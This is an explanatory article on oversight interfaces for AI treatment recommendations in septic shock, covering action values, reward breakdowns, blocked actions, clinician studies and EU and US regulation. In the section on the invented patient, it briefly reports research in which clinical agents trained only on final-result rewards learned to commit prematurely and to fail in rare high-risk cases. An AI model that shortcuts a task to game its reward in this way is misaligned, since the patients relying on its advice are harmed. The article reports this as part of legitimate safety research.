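# Interfaces for human oversight of AI clinical recommendations: candidate actions, reward breakdowns and blocked actions

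## What an oversight interface shows, to whom and why

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they make a decision. Older forms include reminders, ready-made sets of prescriptions for common conditions and alerts about drug interactions, and most run on handwritten rules. Newer systems learn from large collections of patient records, and some recommend a specific treatment. Hospitals that use such a system usually expect a clinician to check the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

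An *oversight interface* is the set of screens and controls a person uses to review, change, reject or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Some interfaces show only the recommended treatment. Others include an *inspection panel*, which shows how the recommendation arose: the other treatments the system considered, each one's score, which ones a safety rule removed, and any warnings.

What a panel can show depends on how the system arrives at its advice. Much of the research concerns the single decision of how much fluid and noradrenaline to give a patient in septic shock. It also relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which software learns what to do at each step from the outcomes of past sequences of decisions.

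### Septic shock as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluid alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so the patient also needs a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Over 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety.

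The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. It recommends noradrenaline (norepinephrine) as the first vasopressor and an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg. If the patient's tissues still receive too little blood after that first fluid, the campaign accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on factors such as heart failure, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. The doctor therefore has to make much the same choice every few hours without a firm rule to follow.

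*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) uses sepsis to explain how reinforcement learning describes a treatment problem. The *state* is the system's description of the patient at the moment of decision, drawn from vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. An *action* is a treatment, here a dose of fluid paired with a dose of noradrenaline, and a *candidate action* is one the system considered for this patient at this moment. The *reward* is a number that stands in for a good clinical outcome, and training adjusts the system to maximize the total reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

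Mistakes in these definitions carry through to the advice. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. They also say the state must contain what a clinician would need to know to dose a vasopressor well, such as the patient's heart disease and what happened in the past 24 hours.

The number most likely to appear on an inspection panel is the *action value*, or Q-value. It is the system's estimate of total future reward if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an action a in a state s,

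Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over the courses the illness might take, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The words "follows its policy afterwards" matter to anyone reading the number. The value of giving 500 ml of fluid now assumes that the system's own policy sets every later dose as well. If a doctor takes this one suggestion and then goes her own way, the patient receives a course of treatment that the number does not describe.

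### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician, the system behind much of this research, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. A clustering method then sorted them into 750 groups of similar blocks, and each group became a state. This keeps the problem small enough to solve, but two patients in the same group get the same recommendation, even where a doctor would see an important difference between them.

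To define the actions, the researchers divided the fluid given over four hours into five levels: none, up to 50 ml, 50 to 180 ml, 180 to 530 ml, and more than 530 ml. They also divided vasopressor doses into five levels, the highest being above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. This gave 25 combinations, and for each state they removed those that clinicians had rarely used.

The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards. The records from the other hospitals had no 90-day follow-up, so their rewards were based on survival to discharge instead. Because the reward depends only on survival, an action value is close to a survival estimate. Without the discount γ, a value of Q corresponds to a survival chance of (Q + 100)/200, so a value of 60 means 80%. The researchers set γ at 0.99, which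 makes this conversion less exact. For a patient certain to survive, 14 steps of discounting reduce the value from 100 to about 87.

The AI Clinician's reward depends on survival and ignores blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, by pointing to trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements such as blood pressure or oxygenation led to worse survival. A *reward breakdown* shows how much each named component of the reward, or *reward channel*, contributes to an action's value. The AI Clinician has only one channel, so a panel showing its breakdown would have one bar.

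The system's policy appeared to outperform the clinicians. On a scale from −100 to +100, its median estimated value at the other hospitals was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the clinicians.

But no patient in the study received a dose on the system's advice. The comparison uses *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a policy would have performed from the records of patients whom clinicians treated by their own judgement. The estimate relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and there may be few of them. Gottesman and colleagues report that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of a few dozen.

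Those patients may also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs at all mostly scored higher than the clinicians. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said that this estimate counts only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest, and that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors did. Their explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it also shows that such scores can depend heavily on which patients' treatment happens to match the policy.

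The AI Clinician is a research prototype. In 2019 its makers called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds the same gap between research prototype and clinical use across the field. A policy's high score on historical data is not evidence that the policy will improve care.

### Recommending, drafting and acting

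The AI Clinician only recommends a dose. A doctor still has to write the order, and she can disagree at that point. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this setting with 228 critical care physicians and a newer system that ranks twelve treatment plans.

A language-model agent works with text and may propose a question for the patient, a test, a diagnosis or a whole plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, Google's g-AMIE, which was tested in simulated consultations with actors as patients. The agent takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician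 reads these alongside the transcript in a "clinician cockpit", edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. Such an agent has no fixed grid of doses with a value for each, so its panel has to show other material, such as the evidence behind a draft or the steps that led to it.

A closed-loop vasopressor controller reads the patient's blood pressure continuously and adjusts the infusion by itself unless somebody stops it. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) covers six randomised trials with 215 patients. In the trials that measured it, the controllers kept blood pressure within the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than staff who adjusted the infusion by hand. Only one trial, with 39 patients, concerned septic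 shock, and the pooled data are too limited to show whether the controllers reduced harm to patients. Adjustment by hand remains the standard of care, according to the review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*.

Nobody can approve each change that a closed-loop controller makes. The person in charge sets a target, watches the trend, answers alarms, stays ready to stop the controller, and reviews most changes afterward. Zhao argues that a system should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. The same reasoning applies to its interface. A panel that helps a doctor weigh a recommendation over two minutes may be no use to a nurse who has to decide whether to switch off a pump.

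### The reviewer and the operator

The *reviewer* is the clinician who decides on the recommendation for one patient. The *operator* is the person or team responsible for the system's behaviour across patients, such as a clinical safety officer. Both can look at the same faulty recommendation and need different information from the screen.

Suppose a system recommends a litre of fluid for a patient whose heart cannot cope with it. The reviewer has to see that the advice is wrong for this patient before a nurse gives the fluid. The operator has to find out whether the system gives that advice to most patients with heart failure, whether it started after a software update, and how often reviewers went along with it. An *override* is a clinician's decision to dismiss a warning or depart from a recommendation. It ends the reviewer's work on the case and becomes data for the operator. Zhao lists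 overrides among the things to monitor after launch, along with the mix of recommended actions, outcomes in different patient groups and changes in data quality.

### An invented patient

The following case is invented, including all its numbers, and will serve as the running example. A woman of 71 who weighs 70 kg has long-standing heart failure and now has septic shock from pneumonia. She has already received 3,000 ml of fluid, about 43 ml per kilogram. Noradrenaline is running at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg, a little below the 60 to 65 that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests for patients of 65 and over. Her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is still high. An equally invented system, which can recommend but cannot act, considers four candidate actions for the next four hours:

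- **A:** 500 ml of fluid, noradrenaline unchanged.
- **B:** no fluid, more noradrenaline (0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute).
- **C:** no change, meaning no further fluid and noradrenaline at its present rate.
- **D:** 1,000 ml of fluid, noradrenaline unchanged.

More than one of these options has merit. Fluid may raise her pressure, but it may also overload a weak heart and fill her lungs with water, and D gives twice as much fluid as A. Noradrenaline raises the pressure without adding volume, but it makes the heart pump against tighter vessels. C gives the earlier treatment time to work, but her pressure stays too low in the meantime. The guideline lists heart failure as a reason to consider restricting fluid and leaves the decision to the clinician. It also suggests guiding fluid treatment by testing how the circulation responds, for instance by raising the patient's legs. A panel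 that lists only A to D will not remind anyone of that test.

Whether two candidates get different scores also depends on how the system divides up doses. On the AI Clinician's grid, the four candidates would fall into four different cells. But if B had raised the noradrenaline only to 0.20, it would have shared a cell with C and had the same score.

The panel for this patient sits beside her chart, with the recommended action at the top. The four candidates appear below it, one to a row, each with its action value and a small bar for every reward channel. One row may be grey, which marks a *blocked action*, a candidate that a safety rule removed before the system made its recommendation. A line of text in that row gives the reason. The component that applies such rules is called a *shield*. Warnings appear along the bottom, for example that the latest lactate result is six hours old. Three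 buttons let the reviewer accept the recommendation, reject it or change the dose.

One reason to build an oversight interface is that a reviewer who sees only an agent's final action cannot tell whether the agent gathered the evidence or guessed correctly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated clinical tasks in which the agent chooses what to ask before it commits to an action. When they rewarded only the final result, average scores often rose while the agents learned to commit too early, sometimes after a single question, and to fail in rare high-risk cases. The high-risk results are tentative because the held-out diagnostic set contained only two such cases.

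However, no clinicians took part in those experiments, and a panel helps only if the reviewer has time to read it and can recognise a warning sign in it. A tidy row of scores could also encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it. The claim that showing more of the system's workings improves review therefore needs testing. If it is true, reviewers in the invented case who see the panel should reject D more often when D is wrong, and accept B more often when B is right, than reviewers who see only the recommendation.

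## What clinicians ask for and what the law requires

Interviews and observation show what clinicians look for on an inspection panel and how they use it, but not whether the panel improves their decisions. Most of this evidence comes from two studies of sepsis treatment. Neither study showed clinicians a reward breakdown or a list of blocked actions, so we can only infer how they would interpret those displays.

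### A sepsis recommender and 24 clinicians

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on newer records from 18,143 patients and built an interface for it. Their 24 participants all worked in intensive care in one American hospital system. Fifteen were attendings (senior physicians), three were fellows (qualified doctors training in intensive care) and six were advanced practice providers (non-physicians who make their own treatment decisions).

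Each participant thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from the records. One half of the screen held the patient's history, with charts of vital signs and laboratory results and abnormal values in red. The other half changed with each patient, always in the same order:

- no advice from the system;
- a sentence recommending doses of fluid and vasopressor;
- the sentence, plus a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the system classified the patient;
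- the sentence, plus a bar chart of five possible treatments ranked by action value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

The chart of measurements showed why the AI Clinician had put this patient in one of its 750 groups, but not why it recommended one dose over another for that group. The chart could not explain, for example, why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. One participant could not see the reason and went against the advice.

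On seven-point scales, participants still rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the sentence alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. The gains for the bar chart of treatments were not statistically significant. Participants' confidence in their own treatment choices did not differ significantly between the four versions, but they rated the cases 1.08 points harder with the bar chart than with no advice. The researchers think the explanations gave people more to weigh, especially when the advice went against their own judgement.

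Participants matched the system's advice on both fluids and vasopressors in about 42% of decisions, whichever version they saw. Without advice, they matched it by coincidence 33% of the time. Agreement with the treatment that most attendings chose unaided fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it, but only six of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the attendings' choice fully matched the system's advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 24 decisions per version the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The fixed order is another weakness because participants had the most practice by the time they reached the bar chart.

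The study also cannot measure *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, because nobody knows the right answer for these patients. The researchers picked moments when the system's advice differed from what clinicians usually did, so a participant who agreed with the system may have been making a mistake.

The recordings of participants thinking aloud are more informative. Seven participants ignored the advice in every decision. Three either followed it completely or set it aside, depending on how sure they already were, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve took some of the advice and left the rest, which the researchers call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 assisted decisions, they agreed with the advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not both. In 12, they considered the exact dose, most often rejecting it. Some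 agreed with the plan but wanted to give fluid first and add noradrenaline a couple of hours later if the blood pressure had not risen. Seniority did not explain these differences, since the two most trusting participants were both attendings.

An interface with only two buttons, accept and reject, cannot record negotiation accurately. A doctor who gives the recommended fluid but postpones the noradrenaline has to press one of them, and neither describes what she did. An operator who later counts overrides would then count many partial agreements as refusals or miss them altogether.

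Participants also objected to the advice itself, and a better display of the same calculation would not meet these objections. The system's third level of fluid was 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours at a time. Eight expected the system to follow the sepsis guidelines and became doubtful when it did not. Eleven wanted information that the system never had, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs.

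### Eight kinds of cue

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how each piece of information on a screen affected clinicians' thinking. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. Then they asked 25 physicians, all fellows, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated patients, three with some form of AI display and one without. For each patient, the software drew its cues from the 100 most similar patients in past records.

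| Cue | What the screen showed | What it did to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three ways in which the patient resembled similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could detect |
| Unusual features | The ways in which the patient differed most from them | Sent fellows back to conflicting data, sometimes to revise their assessment |
| Risk score | The chance of death, or of later needing a vasopressor | A high or low score added confidence; a middling one prompted a test, such as a small dose of fluid |
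| Difference in risk by plan | Whether similar patients who received a given plan had a different risk | A difference could decide between two plans or raise doubts about one; no difference reassured fellows that either would do |
| How common an action was | The share of similar patients who received it | A common action reassured; a rare one led some fellows to drop their plan |
| Peer consensus | Whether more than 60% of similar patients received the same plan | Consensus confirmed or changed a choice; its absence suggested that there was no single right answer |
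| Mention of a plan | A treatment named anywhere on the screen | Led fellows to consider it |
| Recommended plan | One plan presented as best | Fellows adopted it if it fitted their own assessment, and otherwise adjusted it, rejected it or looked for a reason behind it |

Merely mentioning a plan can prompt clinicians to consider it, which matters for lists of candidate actions. One patient was a man in his seventies whose worsening oxygen needs might have come from too much fluid. Every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. One of the six who saw no display considered them. A list of candidates can therefore remind a reviewer of a sensible option. It might also suggest a poor one, and it is an open question whether a greyed-out row with a warning would do the same.

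Flagging unusual features had a different effect. One woman's record included heart valve disease, but her latest heart scan showed none. The cue flagged the old diagnosis, which suggested caution about giving fluid. It led four of the five fellows who saw it to spend longer on her heart function, conclude that the valve problem had resolved and judge that she could take more fluid. None of the six who saw no display gave her more than a litre.

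Information about other doctors' choices can push clinicians toward a treatment it does not support. In one case, a woman in her eighties risked needing a ventilator if she received more fluid. Many fellows were choosing between fluid and a vasopressor, and all of those who learned that most clinicians had withheld vasopressors from similar patients chose fluid. The doctor who had actually treated her gave diuretics. That does not prove the fellows wrong, but other clinicians' avoidance of vasopressors was weak support for giving her fluid, which had a known danger.

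These counts are small, with five or six decisions for each display and patient, and the researchers did not try to measure whether any cue improved treatment. The table describes how cues can work, but measuring their effects on decisions requires larger experiments, such as the one with 228 physicians.

The same clinicians had little use for a cue when a guideline already settled the decision, except as confirmation. Early in sepsis, for example, they readily start fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics because delay may do more harm than overtreatment. They were more interested in cues for decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give or how to withdraw several treatments as a patient recovers. Some wanted to form their own impression before seeing the system's, and to return to the unusual features if the patient failed to improve.

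In difficult cases, the clinicians preferred what one of them called "true data", meaning outcomes and treatment patterns from identifiable patients like this one. They were frustrated when the software had too few similar patients to provide any information about the plan they favoured. One fellow wanted a shorter list, and asked why the software should show C and D at all if reasonable doctors would choose A or B. A panel that shows blocked actions includes the kind of options this fellow objected to. Hiding them shortens the list, but the reviewer can then no longer notice that a safety rule has removed a treatment her patient needs.

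### Checking outputs in bulk

Operators have to oversee many outputs at once, and there is little research on what they want from a screen. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, using a task unrelated to clinical care. Their 12 participants were students and researchers in computer science and psychology, and none took part as a clinician. In four workshops, they checked an AI system's grading of student tests and then designed an interface for that task on paper.

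The researchers gave participants 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and concluded that they should check only a selection, such as answers with no marks, full marks or marks close to the pass mark.

In the discussions, participants wanted to know their role, understand what the AI was good at and how it reached its marks, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other people or with the AI. Two groups deliberately left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers because these buttons encourage users to grade everything again. Others wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and begin with the least certain. From these ideas and a theory of what makes work satisfying, Faas and colleagues drew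 up twelve points for designers to consider.

Some of this probably applies to a clinical safety officer looking through a month of recommendations, but it applies poorly to the reviewer, who is responsible for one patient and cannot skip him just because the system seems confident. The physician in Google's clinician cockpit likewise has to decide on every draft message.

### Needs and the time they take

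Taken together, the three studies suggest several needs that cost a reviewer little time once the developers have met them:

- Evidence, available before anyone uses the system, that following it improves outcomes. Participants in the 2023 sepsis study asked for this and most often suggested a randomised trial.
- Controls for accepting one treatment without the other, changing a dose or postponing it. This need follows from how the twelve negotiators behaved in 2023, more than from anything they requested.
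- Options that are realistic for the patient in question, which fellows wanted in the 2026 study.
- A clear statement of the overseer's task and a way to find the cases that most need attention. The evidence here comes from the grading workshops, not from clinicians.

Other wishes compete with the time available:

- A chance to study the patient before seeing the system's advice (2026). This turns one look at the screen into two.
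- A reason when the advice departs from guidelines. The eight participants who expected the 2023 system to follow them would presumably want one, and they would have to read it while deciding.
- The outcomes of similar patients under each plan, with the number of patients behind each figure (2026). Such figures take time to interpret, and they may be missing for the very plan the doctor has in mind.
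- Room for bedside findings that the system lacks (2023). Somebody has to go and do the leg raise or the ultrasound scan.

The teams on rounds typically reviewed five to ten patients in two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes per patient, and blood pressure was only one of many matters to cover. The 2023 participants who ignored the system still spent effort on understanding it. Lack of time is a slightly smaller problem for later, discretionary decisions, where clinicians wanted the most help and usually have longer to think. It is most serious when a patient suddenly deteriorates.

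These lists can guide design, but they do not prove that meeting a need would help patients. In the 2023 study, usefulness ratings rose while agreement stayed flat, and other experiments have found that people can misjudge how a display affects their decisions.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients is normally a medical device under EU law, and AI in a device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. The negotiators of the 2026 amendments kept that classification, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

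Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers information for the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. The maker must design the system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, input data and arrangements for human oversight, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Most of this information could be in a manual instead of on a panel.

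Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

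For the septic woman's panel, this means at least a usable way to reject the advice and enough information to understand it. If the panel shows an action value of 60, the reviewer needs to know what it estimates. A reward breakdown could help the reviewer interpret the number, and a list of blocked actions could help her notice a faulty safety rule. Article 14 mentions neither, and a maker could try to comply by other means, such as training, plain-language warnings and a record of the system's known weaknesses. The oversight measures must also suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so a closed-loop controller needs a stop control far more than a system that only recommends.

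None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date for high-risk systems outside such products is 2 December 2027.

The same regulation put machinery under a separate regime, with its own product law as the main framework, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and device law, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for them too. If legislators agree before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to a sepsis recommender.

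### United States law

In the United States, the question is whether software counts as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify for the exemption, the software must inform or advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals from devices, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The last condition is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

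The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. For software to meet the independent-review test, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, an outline of its method, the data behind it and validation results. The FDA also recommends showing the professional relevant facts about the case, such as missing or unexpected data. In the running example, the warning that the lactate result is six hours old is one such fact.

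The guidance also affects lists of candidate actions. In 2022 the FDA took the view that software would count as a device if it recommended a single specific treatment instead of offering options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In septic shock several options are often defensible, so a maker who wants the exemption still has a legal reason to show more than one. The maker has no comparable legal reason to show the parts of each option's score.

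However, a recommender for septic shock may fail the exemption's test whatever its panel contains, because the FDA considers that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues read the 2022 guidance as meaning that treatment systems such as the AI Clinician should be regulated as devices. If a product is regulated as a device, the FDA judges its safety and effectiveness through its ordinary device procedures, and the exemption's test no longer determines what the panel must show. A closed-loop controller also falls outside the exemption, because it reads a continuous signal and acts on it.

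A separate set of American rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC (2024) introduced a certification standard for decision support that, from January 2025, required developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, lists what these covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, and its validation, performance and maintenance.

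All of these were facts about the tool. A doctor could learn from them that developers had tested a sepsis model on few patients with heart failure, but not why the model had recommended a litre of fluid for her patient.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 final rule of 28 October 2026 removes every source attribute for decision support and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Developers may still have to provide such information under their contracts with hospitals,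 FDA requirements or nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

None of these laws necessarily requires a reward breakdown or a list of blocked actions. A hospital that wants either will usually have to ask for it when buying the system, which makes sense if the display helps reviewers make better decisions.

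## Candidate actions and their estimated values

The simplest inspection panel lists each treatment the system considered and its value. For the woman with septic shock and heart failure, the invented system gives 0.55 to A (500 ml of fluid), 0.58 to B (more noradrenaline) and 0.47 to C (no change), so it recommends B. D is missing because a safety rule has blocked it. Each value is a total over several reward channels, so 0.58 does not mean a 58% chance of survival.

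B leads A by 0.03. Whether that lead should matter to the doctor depends on how the system arrived at the two numbers.

### Learning a value from past patients

A common way to learn action values is Q-learning. Each step in a past patient's record supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. All values start at zero. The software then works through the steps and adjusts the value of the treatment in each one:

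Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate that combines the reward just received with the value of the best action in the next state. The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. Suppose B has a value of 0.50 for patients like this woman. In the next record, a patient received B, got no reward in that step and moved to a state whose best action has a value of 0.62. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, B's value rises to 0.512. If the only reward is for survival at the end of the record, many passes through the data carry that result back to the values of earlier decisions.

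Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a sepsis system this way on about 14,700 patients. The software drew a patient's record at random a million times, using each record about 70 times on average. This repetition lets the estimated values settle but adds no new patients, so if only five patients in a given state received a treatment, its estimated value depends on what happened to those five, however long the training runs.

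### Treatments that few patients received

A treatment can look better than it is when only a few patients have received it. If a treatment works half the time, at least three patients will do well in 31% of four-patient samples, making the treatment look at least 75% successful. In samples of 100 patients, a success rate that high almost never occurs by chance.

Q-learning makes the problem worse because it uses the highest estimated value in each state. An action whose value is overestimated by chance is more likely to have the highest estimate than one whose value is underestimated, and the update then carries the inflated value back to earlier states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, note that standard reinforcement learning tends to overestimate the value of treatments that clinicians have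 rarely or never tried. Zhao also warns that a policy may recommend rare actions where the records support them least.

More records would reduce the noise but not the confounding, which arises when the patients who receive a treatment differ from those who do not. Gottesman and colleagues note that severely ill septic patients may receive fluid earlier than others and still do worse. A careless analyst would blame the early fluid. This error is especially likely with rare treatments, since a doctor who departs from normal practice usually has a reason, which may not be in the data.

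Developers can reduce this problem by excluding rare actions. Tang and colleagues kept an action only if clinicians had used it at least five times in that state, which still lets in some very noisy values. Zhang and colleagues were stricter in their study of low blood pressure in 15,653 intensive-care stays. They reduced treatment to four choices: nothing, fluid, a vasopressor or both. Their system gave advice only where at least two of these choices had each been used for more than ten similar patients. This reduced 102,844 hourly time points to 19 kinds of situation. The effective sample size for evaluating the new policies was 705 to 785, compared with a few hundred or fewer in other recent attempts on the same data.

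Some of the resulting advice was still doubtful. For the patients with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients had poor outcomes whatever doctors did, so the software estimated little benefit from treating them. The policy recommended more fluid and vasopressor for another group of patients, who had already received a lot of both and needed a lot of oxygen. Clinicians may hold back fluid from such patients to keep it out of their lungs. The woman in the running example has a similar problem, and the software could make the same mistake with her even if its estimated value were based on many past patients.

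### Reading a gap of 0.03

A row on the panel therefore needs three numbers: the value, its uncertainty, and how often clinicians gave the treatment to similar patients. For the invented case, they might look like this:

| Candidate | Value | Standard error | Similar past patients who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 ml of fluid | 0.55 | 0.05 | 96 of 350 |
| B: more noradrenaline | 0.58 | 0.05 | 104 of 350 |
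| C: no change | 0.47 | 0.05 | 99 of 350 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of patients to another. If the errors in the estimates for A and B are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The gap is only 0.03, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.17. On these numbers alone, A has about a one in three chance of being the better treatment. Even B's lead of 0.11 over C is uncertain, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.25. A panel that only shows B in bold at the top omits this uncertainty.

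The doctor can use the last column to check the other two. If four patients had received B instead of 104, its standard error would be about 0.25, and that estimate would itself be unreliable. A low count also suggests that the patients who received the action may have been unusual. However, the column also shows her what her colleagues did, which can sway her even when they were wrong.

A standard error covers only chance variation, not confounding or a poor choice of method. Tang and colleagues used two established techniques to evaluate one of their policies on the same test patients. On a scale from −100 to 100, one technique estimated the policy's value at 84.3 (standard error 0.63) and the other at 89.7 (standard error 0.32). The 5.4-point difference is many times either standard error. These figures describe a whole policy, not a single action, but the true uncertainty is probably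 also larger than the stated range when a panel prints "0.58 ± 0.05" for an action.

### Keeping every action close to the best

If the data don't show whether A or B is better, the system could recommend both. A *set-valued policy* does this by giving each state a set of acceptable actions instead of one. The simplest rule keeps every action whose value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best value, where ζ (zeta) is the share of value the designers are willing to give up. With ζ at 0.1, the threshold for the septic woman is 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.522, so the system keeps A and B and drops C. The doctor can then choose between A and B based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or what the patient wants.

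The list depends heavily on ζ. At ζ = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.551, which excludes A by 0.001. At ζ = 0.2, it falls to 0.464, and the list includes C again. The rule also ignores the standard errors, so it can exclude a treatment whose estimated value is not statistically distinguishable from the best.

Tang and colleagues also point out that an ordinary action value assumes the best action follows at every later step, but a doctor choosing from a list may pick the second-best option each time. A loss of up to 10% looks acceptable at one decision, but repeating it over six decisions, or one day of four-hour blocks, can reduce the value to 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the best value.

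The proposed remedy is to calculate each action's value more pessimistically, by assuming that the doctor will choose the worst listed action in every later state. The software then keeps an action only if this lower value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best achievable value. On the woman's panel, A's pessimistic value, rather than its present 0.55, would have to reach 0.522.

The researchers proved that a unique solution exists if a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Neither assumption holds for their sepsis system, because patients can improve and then relapse into a similar condition, and death has a reward of −100. The rule also fails when values are negative. If the best action is worth −20, 90% of that is −18, and no action reaches it. For the sickest patients, whose states have negative values, the software reverted to ordinary Q-learning.

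In small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid, the method found several nearly equal routes and stayed within its guaranteed maximum loss. It became unstable when ζ was large or when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. In the sepsis test, with ζ set to 0.05, half of all states had more than one acceptable action. The policy's value was 8% lower than that of the best single-action policy by one estimate and about 3% lower by the other.

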